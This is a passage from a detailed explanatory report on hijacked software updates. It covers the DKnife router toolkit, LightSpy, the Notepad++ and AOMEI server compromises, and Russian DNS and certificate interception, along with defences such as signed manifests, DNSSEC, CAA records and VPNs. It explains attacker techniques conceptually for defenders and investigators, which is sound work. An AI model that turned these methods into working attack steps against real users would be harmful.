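The archive contained a replacement program that installs DarkNimbus and ShadowPad, another backdoor used by China-linked groups. The ShadowPad files carry signatures from a software company in Chengdu, China, and Talos found 17 samples containing the two backdoors with the same signer. An updater that checks for its own maker's signature would reject these files, but a person who downloads a program in a browser may not check who signed it.

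DKnife's yitiji component (Chinese for "all-in-one") creates a false device on the router, and victims download the malware from it. The device has a private address, so the download looks like traffic from another machine on the local network. The router fetches the malware and passes it on, so only the private address would be visible to antivirus software on the victim's computer. Spellbinder's victims connect to the attackers' server on the internet, and that connection might be detected using a list of known malicious addresses.

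### Hijacking Android app updates

Android apps that check for their own updates often rely on a manifest, as Windows programs do. DKnife intercepts the request for the manifest and returns a false one that links to the device it created on the router. Cisco Talos found 185 such manifests in the archive. Most were for popular Chinese services, including news, video, photo editing, shopping, taxi, gaming and pornography apps.

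Installing a malicious update is harder on Android than on Windows because, as Citizen Lab found, Android won't replace an app with one signed using a different key. The user would normally have to approve the update as a separate app. Many might well do so, since the prompt would follow an update notice in an app they trust. Talos doesn't say what the malicious apps looked like or whether anyone installed one.

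TheWizards prepared a way around this obstacle. ESET obtained a false update instruction from the group's hijacking node. The instruction offered the Android version of QQ a plugin, which is extra code that an app downloads and runs itself. Android checks signatures when a user installs an app, but it leaves apps to check their own plugins. The plugin was the DarkNimbus backdoor, which ESET tracks as DarkNights. If QQ loaded it, the backdoor would have QQ's permissions, such as access to the microphone if the user had granted it. ESET saw no victims in its telemetry and doesn't report whether QQ accepted the plugin.

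DKnife's own update process is no safer than the ones it attacks. The component that collects malicious Android apps uses plain HTTP to fetch a list of links and MD5 hashes and to download the apps, which it then checks against the list. Anyone on the path between the infected router and the attackers' server could replace both the list and the apps.

### False DNS answers and email passwords

DKnife's operators can give it a list of domain names and the false address to return for each. They can also set up an attack on a particular target, with limits on how often it happens and how long it lasts. Cisco Talos showed that DKnife could forge DNS answers but could not tell which sites the operators had chosen, because the archive contained only a blank template for targeted attacks and no general list of domains. However, four domain names belonging to JD, a large Chinese online retailer,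 are built into the code, and for these DKnife returns the private address of the false device on the router.

The sslmm component tries to read encrypted traffic by accepting the user's TLS connection in place of the real server, decrypting the data and passing it on. It handles websites as well as POP3 and IMAP, the protocols mail programs use to fetch messages. Talos found that it steals the usernames and passwords of a major Chinese email provider's customers and sends them to the attackers.

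This works only if the mail program accepts the component's own certificate as the mail server's. The certificate is self-signed, so no recognised authority has vouched for it. Talos lists two certificates. One claims to cover JD's domain names. The other gives its owner as "Default Company Ltd", an unchanged placeholder, and is valid for almost a hundred years.

A mail program that checks certificates correctly would find that no authority it trusts had signed either one. It should then disconnect before sending the password. The attack could still work if the program skips the check or the user continues past a warning.

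Talos suggests that DarkNimbus may prepare infected devices to accept the false certificate, but had no files to confirm this. The idea is plausible, though attackers with a backdoor on the device would probably have easier ways to get an email password. DKnife can also show victims fake login pages.

### How DKnife is connected to TheWizards

Cisco Talos looked for other servers with the same open ports and settings as known DKnife servers. One of them was hosting WizardNet, TheWizards' backdoor, and sending false update instructions almost identical to those ESET had recorded in the QQ case. The archive name and stated file size are the same in both, although the hashes differ. Two different archives are unlikely to have the same size, so the attackers probably reused a template and changed only some of the values. The size might have come from a genuine Tencent reply, which anyone could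 have copied, but the download links also follow the same pattern as DKnife's.

Both toolkits also deliver DarkNimbus, and DKnife was built to work with it. To get the address of its control server, the Android version of the backdoor requests a page on Baidu's translation site that returns nothing. DKnife recognises the request and answers with the address. Talos has both the code that makes the request and the code that answers it, whereas in the NSPX30 case ESET had only the malware that made such requests and had to infer that something on the network answered them.

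Trend Micro first described DarkNimbus for Android in December 2024, in an analysis of a group it calls Earth Minotaur, which mainly targets Tibetan and Uyghur communities. In January 2025 Intelligence Online identified the backdoor's supplier as Sichuan Dianke Network Security Technology, also known as UPSEC. ESET concluded that the company supplied tools to TheWizards as a "digital quartermaster", but wrote more cautiously in its press release that the company and the group "appear to be linked".

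DKnife may have come from the same company. The word "dianke" appears in one of its file names, in the changes it makes to the startup script and in an encryption key. Talos doesn't comment on the word or mention UPSEC. The certificate from "Default Company Ltd" lists Chengdu, and the firm whose signature was on the ShadowPad files is also in Chengdu. This evidence isn't conclusive, because "dianke" can be an ordinary abbreviation for electronic technology and anyone can write any city in a self-signed certificate. But together with the way DKnife and DarkNimbus communicate, it makes a common developer likely.

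Even if Spellbinder and DKnife share a developer, that would not identify who was operating them. TheWizards might use Spellbinder inside offices and DKnife on gateways, or a supplier might sell both to several customers and set up servers for them. Talos's phrase "shared development or operational lineage" allows for either possibility. ESET tracks TheWizards separately from Earth Minotaur, even though both use DarkNimbus, because their targets, servers and other tools differ. DarkNimbus on a computer is therefore weaker evidence of who the attacker is than MgBot, which ESET had seen only Evasive Panda use. Records of who controlled the servers would be better evidence, but nobody has published any.

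It is also unclear whom DKnife's operators were targeting. Talos assesses with high confidence that they are linked to China, because of the language in the code and settings and the use of ShadowPad. It believes they mainly target Chinese speakers, but it obtained settings from only one server, and others could have different targets. Talos doesn't rule out a wider campaign, partly because TheWizards had victims in the Philippines, Cambodia and the United Arab Emirates. Two of the four JD domain names in the code end in Thailand's country code, which is another small hint of wider targeting.

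Talos's findings on DKnife concern the language and apps of the people whose traffic it intercepts, and those people could be using a router in any country. The title of Infosecurity Magazine's article, *Chinese-Made Malware Kit Targets Chinese-Based Routers and Edge Devices*, therefore goes further than the evidence.

### LightSpy on routers

LightSpy, a surveillance toolkit sold as a product, also runs on routers. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Dmitry Bestuzhev and Dmitry Melikov of the security company Arctic Wolf reported that LightSpy used at least 117 servers, 33 of them in China. They started with one known server in Beijing and found others with similar certificates. Ticong (2026) writes in *China-Linked Surveillance Platform Spans at Least 117 Servers, Targets Routers* that the researchers confirmed infections on two MikroTik routers, one in South Africa and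 one in the Czech Republic. The 117 servers are the operators' own infrastructure, so the figure doesn't show how many people they spied on.

*LightSpy Expands Command List to Include Social Media Platforms* (February 2025) mentions LightSpy's ability to infect routers, along with versions for Windows, macOS and Linux. The Black Hat presentation later added two confirmed cases of router infection. On an infected router, LightSpy can change the administrator's login details and the DNS settings, send traffic through a proxy server and collect Wi-Fi passwords.

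LightSpy's operators were in a position to hijack updates, because changing the DNS settings would be enough to redirect an update request to a hijacking node. But nobody has shown that they did, and none of the published accounts of the two infections describes a false update, a replaced download or malware that reached a phone or computer through the router. The Straits Times' *A Chinese spyware tool operates in 13 countries, cyber firm says* reports only that the router malware lets hackers intercept and relay data. The infection methods researchers had described by early 2025 were exploits and watering holes, which are websites that attackers compromise because their targets visit them.

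As with DarkNimbus, those operators are hard to identify because several customers use the same tool. Arctic Wolf found pricing tiers, a billing system and a demonstration version, and says that companies, government agencies, military organisations and educational institutions in China use LightSpy. According to SC Media's *Chinese-linked LightSpy spyware expands to over a dozen countries*, a single threat actor runs the platform and sells it to the others. Ticong reports that the researchers traced its development to a small private software company in Shenzhen. They also identified one operator in China, who had used the billing system to order fried chicken from KFC and left his real name and office address in the code. None of this shows which customer, if any, was using the routers in South Africa and the Czech Republic.

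Bestuzhev and Melikov advise owners of MikroTik routers to check for unfamiliar scheduled scripts and changed DNS and proxy settings. Ticong notes that cleaning a laptop or replacing a phone may achieve little if the device's traffic still passes through an infected router.

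## Tampering at the server in the Notepad++ and AOMEI cases

Attackers tampered with updates at the server in two recent cases, those of the text editor Notepad++ in 2025 and the backup program AOMEI Backupper in 2026. In both cases, the first explanation was that someone had intercepted the traffic. Replacing an infected router does not help a user whose updater fetches a malicious file from the genuine server.

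### Notepad++: from suspected interception to the hosting provider

Notepad++ is a free text and code editor for Windows that many programmers and IT staff use. Its updater, WinGUp, gets a manifest with the address of the newest installer from a script on the project's website. In early December 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont reported that he knew of three organisations where intruders had got in through Notepad++. The intruders had been exploring the networks by hand for about two months. According to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* (2026), the victims were telecoms and financial organisations in East Asia.

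Beaumont suggested that the attackers might be inside the chain of internet providers. Little traffic goes to the Notepad++ website, so an attacker in that position could pick out the requests and redirect the downloads, though he thought doing this at any scale would take a lot of resources. On 9 December, Notepad++ (2025) also described the incidents as traffic hijacking and said it did not yet know the method.

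Don Ho, who maintains the editor, gave a different explanation on 2 February 2026, after security experts worked with his former hosting provider. Reuters' *Popular open-source coding application targeted in Chinese-linked supply-chain attack* (2026) identifies the provider as Hostinger, a Lithuanian company. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces in full a letter from the provider that Ho published. The provider's logs indicated that intruders had access to the shared server behind the update script until 2 September 2025, when routine maintenance updated the server's kernel and firmware. They kept login details for the provider's internal services until 2 December and could have used them to redirect some update requests to their own servers.

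The intruders probably reached Beaumont's victims in the second period, because the activity he described began in about October. By then they no longer had access to the server, and neither Ho nor the provider has explained how they would have used other parts of the provider's systems to redirect traffic. Ho wrote in February that the exact mechanism was still under investigation.

The provider's evidence consists of log entries, and in its letter the provider first writes that the server "could have been compromised" and later treats the compromise as a fact. But a server compromise explains how attackers reached several organisations through an update address that begins with "https". Attackers on the network path would have needed to be positioned near each victim or near the server, and to get around TLS.

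Ho's security expert concluded that the attacks ended on 10 November, but the provider could rule out access by the attackers only from 2 December, and Ho used the later date. If the expert is right, neither the strengthening of the Notepad++ updater nor the provider's replacement of the stolen login details ended the attacks, because both happened after the attacks had stopped.

### How the attackers chose their targets

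The intruders had access to a server that hosted other customers' websites, but they searched specifically for the Notepad++ domain, and the provider found no sign that they had targeted the other sites.

The attackers were also selective among Notepad++ users. Ho told Reuters that some users who updated during the compromise received no malicious file, and that he could not see how many had received one. He has not explained how the attackers chose their targets. A web server receives the IP address behind each request, so they could have sent the false manifest only to the addresses of organisations that interested them. In that case, an employee updating at home would probably have received the genuine version.

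This selection made the case look like interception. A researcher who requested the manifest from an ordinary connection would probably have received the genuine one, which is also what would happen if someone were altering the traffic near the victims.

### Who attacked Notepad++

Rapid7's *The Chrysalis Backdoor* (2026) attributes the campaign to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese espionage group that has been active since 2009 and mostly targets organisations in Southeast Asia. The Hacker News (2026) describes the attribution as medium-confidence. Beaumont had named another Chinese group, Violet Typhoon.

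The attackers installed a backdoor called Chrysalis, which nobody had described before, so Rapid7 couldn't identify the group just by recognising its backdoor. ESET was able to do that with MgBot. Splunk's *Lotus Blossom Chrysalis Backdoor* describes three different infection chains, one of which used Metasploit, an attack toolkit that is poor evidence of identity because anyone can use it.

Ho wrote that a Chinese state-sponsored group would explain the highly selective targeting. Criminals can also choose their victims carefully, so the targeting adds little to the evidence from the malware.

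### What the updater failed to check

Rapid7's *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026) emphasises that the attackers did not exploit a flaw in the editor. They got into the server without one, but needed a weak updater to turn a false manifest into an infection. *CVE-2025-15556*, an entry in the vulnerability catalogue of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, covers the updater's missing integrity check and rates it 7.5 out of 10 on one common severity scale.

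The project fixed the updater in stages. According to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ secures update channel in wake of supply chain compromise*, a false manifest could send the updater to another website until version 8.8.8, released on 18 November 2025. That version limited the updater's downloads to GitHub, the code-hosting site where the project publishes its installers. Version 8.8.9, released three weeks later, also checked the installer's certificate and signature, and cancelled the update if either was wrong.

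Even with those checks, an intruder on the web server might have pointed the updater to an old, genuinely signed installer with known flaws. The project therefore began signing the manifest too, and version 8.9.2, released in February 2026, rejects any manifest without a valid signature. ThaiCERT's *Notepad++ Enhances Update Security with “Double-Lock” Mechanism to Mitigate Supply Chain Threats* (2026) calls the two checks a double lock. In the statement, Ho doesn't say whether the project keeps the signing key away from the web server.

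### AOMEI: altered for minutes at a time

AOMEI Backupper copies files and disks on Windows computers. Its background services regularly fetch two configuration files from AOMEI's servers over HTTPS. One file gives the address and MD5 hash of an archive of promotional content, and the other tells the program's pop-up service what to show and what to run. *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026) explains that the program doesn't check a signature on either file. An attacker who changes the first file can therefore supply a hash that matches their own archive. QQ's updater had the same weakness.

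The attackers pointed the first file to a promotional archive that contained their own program. They changed the second file so that the pop-up service opened a page in a one-pixel-square window, and the page started the program. The user saw nothing and didn't have to click anything.

That program, a dropper that Google calls CROSSROAD, installed a backdoor called SHINYROAD, created a scheduled task that ran every three hours, and deleted itself. The task started a genuine, signed component of Radmin, a commercial remote-administration tool, and the component loaded a malicious file the attackers had placed beside it. SHINYROAD gave the attackers a command line on the computer and could run new code they sent. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026), SHINYROAD contacted a single fixed address and had no fallback, so blocking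 that address would cut the attackers off.

Google dates the campaign from April to July 2026, but Google and its subsidiary Mandiant confirmed only three periods of tampering. These lasted ten minutes on 28 May, six minutes on 16 July and five minutes on 20 July. The attackers restored the original files after each one.

A single download of the configuration file at a random time on 28 May had about a 0.7 percent chance of returning the malicious version. A nightly comparison of the server's files with clean copies would have found no difference. Someone investigating an infected computer a week later could request the same address and receive a harmless file, which would suggest that the server had not been tampered with.

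The short periods also limited the number of victims, since only computers that checked for updates in those minutes received the malware. A short period may still be enough for attackers who work quickly. Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026) describes an intruder who uploaded fake updates for cPGuard, a security program for web servers, on 2 November 2026. In a little over 70 minutes, about 2,950 servers installed one of them. The fake update immediately collected password hashes and access keys, and it left a hidden way back in. The intruder had the keys before anyone noticed.

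### How investigators reconstructed the AOMEI attack

The investigation began with two computers in different countries that ran ManageEngine security software. On 28 May the software recorded AOMEI Backupper installing Radmin on both. The customers had set the software to log suspicious activity without blocking it. One customer raised the matter on 7 June, and ManageEngine warned AOMEI the same day.

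By then the dropper had deleted itself, and its hash returned no results on VirusTotal. But the telemetry had recorded program launches, file locations and whether each file was signed, so the researchers could see that Backupper had unpacked the archive into its usual folder and that the pop-up service had then started an unsigned program from there. They found a matching sample by searching VirusTotal for the dropper's product name instead of its hash.

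They also requested the files from AOMEI's servers, got only clean copies and began monitoring the servers continuously. On 16 July they received a malicious version, which disappeared within minutes. Google and Mandiant captured another on 20 July.

These captures are the best evidence in the case. They rule out interception near the two customers, because the researchers received the malicious file themselves from another place. One of ManageEngine's earlier arguments, that the malicious program arrived through Backupper's own unpacking process, was weaker. It makes it unlikely that an intruder already on the computer had put the file there, but the program would have arrived the same way if an attacker had altered the archive in transit.

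AOMEI said it had fixed some possible vulnerabilities after the first warning but could not find the cause (Martin and Greig, 2026, *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*). It found traces of the intrusion in its server logs only after ManageEngine gave it the exact time of the tampering in July. The evidence had therefore survived, but AOMEI had not known where to look in months of records.

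AOMEI says it has found no malicious files since it updated the server, but ManageEngine has not independently verified that the attackers lost their access. By 20 October, AOMEI had not identified or notified infected customers. It should be able to trace some of them if its logs include the IP addresses that downloaded the files during the three periods.

Google tracks the attackers as UNC7017. Their victims included IT companies, telecoms companies and universities in 11 countries, and Google considers the targeting opportunistic. CROSSROAD stopped if the computer was in China or its location could not be determined. Malware authors sometimes add such a rule to avoid trouble with the police where they live, but the ManageEngine researchers warned that the attackers might also have wanted to avoid certain security firms or mislead investigators.

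### Telling server tampering from interception

The two cases suggest several observations that can help an investigator locate the tampering.

| Observation | Tampering in transit | Tampering at the server | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else received the bad file | Usually people behind one router or on one provider's network | Possibly users anywhere | Attackers at the server may select their victims |
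| Address the updater contacted | The attacker's after DNS poisoning, the maker's if someone rewrote HTTP replies | The maker's or its host's | The manifest may link to another address in either case |
| Server's certificate | None over plain HTTP, or one that fails a proper check | Valid for the maker's domain | The program may skip the check |
| Copy fetched from an unrelated network | Genuine | Malicious while the tampering lasts | Short periods of tampering and selected victims |
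| Maker's server logs | No request from the victim, if DNS poisoning diverted it | The victim's request, and perhaps traces of an intruder | Old or missing logs |

A valid certificate is the strongest evidence a victim's own records are likely to contain about where the tampering happened. If the program checked the certificate, the tampering did not happen on the network path. HTTPS can help an investigator locate the tampering even when it hasn't protected the user.

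Infections of unrelated victims are weaker evidence of tampering at the server, because attackers can infect routers in many countries. Kaspersky found Evasive Panda's false DNS answers reaching victims in Türkiye, China and India. The evidence was stronger in the AOMEI case because the two computers received the malware within the same ten minutes. An attacker could have done this from two separate network positions, but a change to one server is a much simpler explanation.

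A copy from an unrelated network is useful mainly when it is malicious. ESET used such a copy to confirm that BigNox's server had been compromised. An investigator can learn little from a clean copy in either of the cases described here. Requesting the file every few minutes can catch short periods of tampering, but this will not help if the server sends the malicious version only to chosen IP addresses. The investigator would then have to request the file from the victim's network, where a malicious reply could come from either the server or the network path unless HTTPS protected the connection.

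This leaves the logs of the software maker and its host, which outsiders cannot inspect. Ho and AOMEI both depended on these logs, and ESET never had the equivalent for QQ. The most useful information a victim can give the maker is therefore the exact time of the download and the IP address it came from, so the maker can look for the request in the logs. If the request isn't there, DNS poisoning becomes much more likely.

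### Protections that work against both

HTTPS protects only against tampering in transit, so it did not help Backupper's users. A publisher's signature can protect against tampering both in transit and at the server. If AOMEI had signed the configuration files with a key kept elsewhere, and the program had checked the signature, it would have rejected any file in which an intruder on the web server had changed the link to the archive. This protection doesn't depend on how long the tampering lasts or who receives the file, so it would have worked during those ten minutes, when nobody was watching the server.

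The signature has to cover the instructions a program receives as well as the software it downloads. On 20 July the AOMEI attackers also used the pop-up channel to make computers log in to a server they controlled, which gave them a hashed form of the Windows user's password. According to Help Net Security, this didn't require running malicious code, so it could have worked on computers where security software blocked the dropper. AOMEI could not have prevented this by signing only its programs.

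Signatures do not help if attackers can tamper with the software before the maker signs it, as apparently happened with DAEMON Tools. Kaspersky's *Popular DAEMON Tools software compromised* (2026) dates the first of the signed malicious installers to 8 April 2026. Kaspersky recorded several thousand infection attempts in more than 100 countries. The attackers infected everyone who installed the program, then chose only about a dozen of the computers to receive further malware.

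## What encrypted connections and protected DNS prevent

HTTPS could not protect AOMEI's users from a compromised server, but it works much better against an attacker on a router or at an internet provider, as long as the program or user rejects false certificates. Two Russian espionage groups got around HTTPS with the unwitting help of users. In a third case, in 2023, someone obtained a genuine certificate for a chat service they did not run.

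### What an attacker can still do to an HTTPS connection

An attacker on the path can usually see which server a computer contacts, even if the DNS query is hidden, because the computer sends the server's name unencrypted at the start of the TLS connection. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, encrypts the name, but both ends have to support it. The names of update servers reveal which programs the computer runs, and so which updaters an attacker could try to deceive.

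The attacker can also delay or block the connection, as DKnife does with the traffic of some Chinese security products. Many updaters that can't reach their server try again later without alerting the user. An attacker could therefore keep someone on a version with a known flaw for as long as the attacker controls the path, and HTTPS does not prevent this. A program can at least warn the user when it has not reached its server for some weeks. The program should not fall back to plain HTTP, because an attacker could block HTTPS to trigger the fallback and then forge the reply.

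If the attacker redirects the connection to a hijacking node, an updater that checks certificates properly rejects the node's false certificate and disconnects. A browser shows a warning and often lets the user continue, unless the website has set a policy called HSTS that removes this option.

### Forest Blizzard and the ignored warnings

Forest Blizzard, also called APT28 or Fancy Bear, belongs to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes its methods in *APT28 exploit routers to enable DNS hijacking operations* (2026). Since 2024 the group has run its own DNS servers and changed the settings of home and small-office routers so that the devices behind them use those servers. TP-Link and MikroTik made most of the routers.

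On one TP-Link model, the group probably used a known flaw that reveals the router's password to someone who has not logged in. It then usually listed its own DNS server first and the original second, so that computers could still find websites if its server failed. The NCSC also found routers with two malicious addresses, which suggests that the group had attacked them more than once.

Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) counts over 200 organisations and 5,000 consumer devices affected by Forest Blizzard's DNS servers. Lumen, an American network operator, saw over 18,000 IP addresses in at least 120 countries communicating with the group's infrastructure at the peak in December 2025. The figures are compatible because the two companies see different traffic and IP addresses don't correspond one-to-one with devices. The devices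 in a home usually share one address, and a provider may give the same home several addresses over a month.

Lumen's victim count also depends on how many queries an address must send to be included. In the month to 13 January 2026, more than 290,000 addresses sent the servers at least one query, about 40,000 sent at least five, and about 18,000 sent at least ten. Lumen considers only the last group to be victims with moderate confidence.

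Most of these people probably noticed nothing, because the attackers' servers gave the correct address for most domain names. For selected names, mostly those of email and login services, the servers gave the address of a machine the attackers controlled. That machine passed traffic between the user and the real service, but could only show the user an invalid certificate. If the user ignored the resulting warning, the attackers could read the emails and copy the login token, which gives access to the account.

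Lumen calls the attack nearly invisible and writes that it required no interaction from the user, but in its own technical description the user sees a warning about an untrusted source and has to ignore it. Both accounts might be accurate if some applications don't check certificates, because those would give no warning. The NCSC reports that the attackers could intercept desktop applications as well as browsers, but neither organisation names an application that doesn't check certificates.

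Some users evidently continued past the certificate warnings. Microsoft observed the attackers intercepting traffic to Outlook on the web and to servers at three or more government organisations in Africa. Lumen saw the intercepting machines connect to email services, including those of foreign ministries and police forces, and treats such a connection as a sign that the attackers had hijacked at least one account. The FBI's *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026) confirms that the group collected passwords, tokens and emails, and urges people to take certificate warnings seriously in email programs as well as browsers.

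Microsoft saw Forest Blizzard use its position only to collect information, but notes that an attacker could also use it to deliver malware. The group could have redirected an update server's domain name as easily as an email service's, and a program that fetched unsigned updates over HTTP would have accepted a malicious one. A program that checked certificates would have been safer than a person with a browser, because it would not have let the user continue after a certificate error.

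Lumen found that Forest Blizzard's attacks on routers became widespread on 6 August 2025, the day after the NCSC published an analysis of another tool the group used to steal Microsoft logins. Lumen sees this as rapid adaptation, but the group more likely expanded a method it already had. It could hardly have built the operation in a day, and Lumen dates the first intercepting machine to May, when the machine received queries from a router linked to the Afghan government.

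In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had sent commands to compromised routers in the United States. The commands restored the provider's DNS settings and blocked the method the attackers had used to get in. Resetting a router to its factory settings undoes this repair. Danny Adamitis of Lumen told CyberScoop that the campaign had stopped. Microsoft warns that correcting the DNS settings does not shut out an attacker who has already stolen a user's login details.

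### Secret Blizzard and the added root certificates

Secret Blizzard, which the American authorities identify as part of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), intercepted the traffic of foreign embassies in Moscow from inside local internet or telecoms providers, according to Microsoft's *Frozen in transit* (2025). The group did not need to break into routers, and Microsoft thinks it probably used Russia's lawful-interception systems. If so, the provider has no intruder to remove, unlike the provider in Volexity's 2023 case.

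Secret Blizzard's attack began with the test Windows runs to check for internet access, which sends a plain HTTP request to a Microsoft address. Hotels and airports intercept this request to show their login pages, and in February 2025 Microsoft saw the group put its targets behind such a page. The operators of CATCHDNS may have had a similar reason for redirecting a Microsoft domain used for the same test.

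The browser then went to a site the attackers controlled, which probably displayed a certificate error and prompted the user to download a program. The program, ApolloShadow, looked like a Kaspersky installer and asked for administrator rights.

Every computer has a list of root certificates, which identify the authorities it recognises. ApolloShadow added two to the Windows list and changed a setting in Firefox, which normally keeps its own list, to make it accept them too. Whoever holds the matching keys can issue a certificate for any website that the infected computer will accept without a warning. Microsoft assesses that this exposed most of the target's browsing to the attackers, including some login tokens and passwords. Cisco Talos suspects, without proof, that DKnife's false certificate relied on similar preparation.

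Like NSPX30, ApolloShadow requested a nonexistent page from a genuine domain, in this case one belonging to DigiCert, a certificate authority. The attackers redirected the request with a false DNS answer and returned a script, which Microsoft could not recover.

An updater that relies on Windows' list of trusted certificates would mistake Secret Blizzard's server for its maker's server. Certificate pinning, which Lumen recommends for company devices, would prevent this by also requiring a particular key or certificate for the maker's server. Pinning makes little difference while malware with administrator rights is running, because the malware could change the updater. It is more useful after a clean-up that removes the malware but leaves the certificates in place.

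### How an attacker can obtain a genuine certificate

Both Russian groups used certificates that no recognised authority had issued for the sites they imitated. An attacker with a genuine certificate does not need the user to ignore a warning or install anything.

When the maker of Tidemark, the invented note-taking program, applies for a certificate, the certificate authority has to confirm that the applicant controls the domain. It may ask the applicant to put a file containing a random value on the web server, or to add a DNS record for the domain, and then check for it. The authority can't rely on HTTPS for this check because the site may not have a certificate yet. Someone who can forge the DNS answers that reach the authority, or divert its web request, can pass the check. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and a false announcement can draw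 a server's traffic into the wrong network.

An attacker who wants a certificate for a software maker's domain is much better placed near the maker's server than near the victim. The certificate authority's validation request travels between the authority and that server and normally does not cross the victim's network, so an implant on the victim's router cannot answer it. The attackers in the 2023 provider case could forge DNS answers for the provider's customers, but this would not have got them a certificate for a software maker whose server and DNS were outside the provider's network.

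In October 2023, the operator of jabber.ru, a Russian chat service, reported that someone had intercepted traffic near the server, at the service's two hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode, and had obtained a certificate in the service's name. Because the certificate was valid, users' programs connected as usual. Landau's *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* (2023) suggests that the German state was probably responsible, but gives no direct evidence.

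The attackers mistakenly let the certificate expire. According to The Record, the operators found no expired certificate on their server, but one appeared on the port that users' programs used for encrypted connections. The investigators confirmed 90 days of interception and believe it may have lasted from 18 April to 19 October. Attackers in the same position could intercept connections to an update server, and an updater that checked only the certificate would accept their files. An updater that also checked for the maker's signature would reject an installer without it.

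### What the new rules for certificates prevent

Since 15 September 2025, certificate authorities have had to confirm their check of a domain from at least two remote locations 500 kilometres or more apart, according to the Swiss authority SwissSign. The minimum rose to three in March 2026 and four in June, and SwissSign says it is due to rise to five in December 2026. These checks can catch a false route or DNS answer that affects only part of the internet, because locations elsewhere still reach the real server.

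Checking control of a domain from several network locations before issuing a certificate would probably not have stopped the jabber.ru attackers, because they controlled the last stretch of network before the server, which every check had to cross.

Hugo Landau had already written a standard, RFC 8657, that could have stopped the jabber.ru attackers. A domain's owner can publish a DNS record, called a CAA record, that lists the authorities allowed to issue certificates for the domain. RFC 8657 also lets the owner specify a particular customer account at the authority. The attackers would then have needed access to the operator's account as well as its traffic. The owner has to protect the record with DNSSEC, or attackers who can intercept the authority's DNS queries could hide it.

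Certificate authorities and browser makers set the rules for certificates through the CA/Browser Forum. The forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025) has required authorities to verify a domain's DNSSEC signatures, if it has any, since 15 March 2026. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* make this compulsory for CAA lookups at an authority's main location and optional at remote ones. If verification fails at the main location, the authority may not treat the failure as permission to issue a certificate.

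The rule on accounts takes effect on 15 March 2027, when CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC098v2* (2026) will require certificate authorities to observe the limits in Landau's extension. Google's Chrome team changed its own policy in February 2026 and already requires authorities that use ACME, an automated system for issuing certificates, to support those limits, according to Feisty Duck's *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory*.

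These rules help only if the software maker signs its domain and publishes the record. The Forum described DNSSEC use among domains with certificates as fairly low in 2025. A government could also order the certificate authority to cooperate, or the company that manages the domain's DNS if that company holds the signing key. Landau advises at-risk services to use companies in countries that are unlikely to help one another.

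Certificate Transparency's public logs can reveal a wrongly issued certificate but do not stop an authority from issuing it. A software maker who monitors the logs may notice a certificate it never requested, and Landau thinks jabber.ru's operators could have discovered the attack this way. He wrote that in 2023 browsers rejected certificates without proof of logging, but most other programs did not check for it and the Forum's rules did not require authorities to log. An attacker could therefore have used an unlogged certificate against many updaters.

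### DNSSEC, encrypted DNS and VPNs against the known attacks

After Volexity described the compromised provider, Singapore's IMDA recommended DNSSEC as a defence. Users and companies can also encrypt their DNS queries or send all their traffic through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel to another network. The table shows the likely effect of each measure on the attacks described in this and earlier sections, if nothing else changed.

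| Attack | DNSSEC | Encrypted DNS | VPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| False DNS answers at the provider, 2023 | Helps with signed domains, if the customer verifies the answers | Helps, if the resolver is outside the provider's network | Helps |
| EdgeStepper on a router | Helps with signed domains, if a device behind the router verifies the answers | Helps, if the device has its own resolver setting | Helps |
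| Forest Blizzard's changed DNS settings | Helps with signed domains, if a device behind the router verifies the answers | Helps, if the device has its own resolver setting | Helps, if the VPN also carries DNS queries |
| Blackwood's apparent changes to HTTP replies | No effect | No effect | Helps, if the interception happens before the end of the tunnel |
| The jabber.ru certificate | Helps, if the domain also limits certificates to one account | No effect | No effect |
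| Altered files on AOMEI's server | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Most computers rely on their resolver to check DNSSEC signatures and accept the reply they get. In the provider case, the attackers changed replies between the public resolvers and the customers, after any check by the resolver. To detect the change, customers would have had to verify the signatures themselves, on each computer or on a resolver inside their own network. This would not have worked for unsigned domains, which have no signatures to verify.

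Where DNSSEC works, a forged answer makes the lookup fail and the program gets no update, which is still much better than a malicious one. For example, an office behind a router infected with EdgeStepper could run its own verifying resolver, which would reject the attackers' false answers for signed domains.

DNSSEC protects only the address lookup. Even if a computer rejects a false DNS answer and gets the real address, its HTTP request still crosses the attacker's equipment, where the attacker can forge the reply. DNSSEC would therefore probably not have helped Blackwood's victims.

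I think DNSSEC is more useful for issuing certificates, because a certificate authority that checks a domain's DNSSEC signatures protects everyone who connects to that domain over HTTPS, including people whose own computers don't check them.

Encrypted DNS protects the query on its way to the resolver, so an attacker on a router or at the provider can't read it or forge the answer. The resolver's operator still sees every name and can give a false answer. Lumen found that one of Forest Blizzard's servers accepted encrypted queries (DNS over TLS) as well as unencrypted ones. Lumen doesn't explain which devices sent the encrypted queries, but some devices automatically encrypt their queries to whatever resolver the router assigns, if that resolver supports it. If a router assigned them the attackers' server, these devices would have sent it their queries over an encrypted connection.

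To avoid this, the user has to choose a resolver in the device's own settings. The device also has to refuse to fall back to ordinary DNS when the encrypted connection fails, since an attacker on the path can block that connection.

A VPN protects more than encrypted DNS does, because it also covers plain HTTP requests. Microsoft advises organisations in Moscow to send all their traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a trusted network, or to use a provider outside Russian control, such as a satellite service. The FBI suggests that organisations with remote workers review their use of VPNs. A VPN would keep an employee's infected home router from altering the traffic inside the tunnel.

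A VPN protects traffic only while its tunnel is running. Windows may test its connection before the VPN starts, and Secret Blizzard's false login page could appear at that moment. Blocking all traffic outside the tunnel would avoid the page, but the computer might then be unable to connect in a hotel that requires a login.

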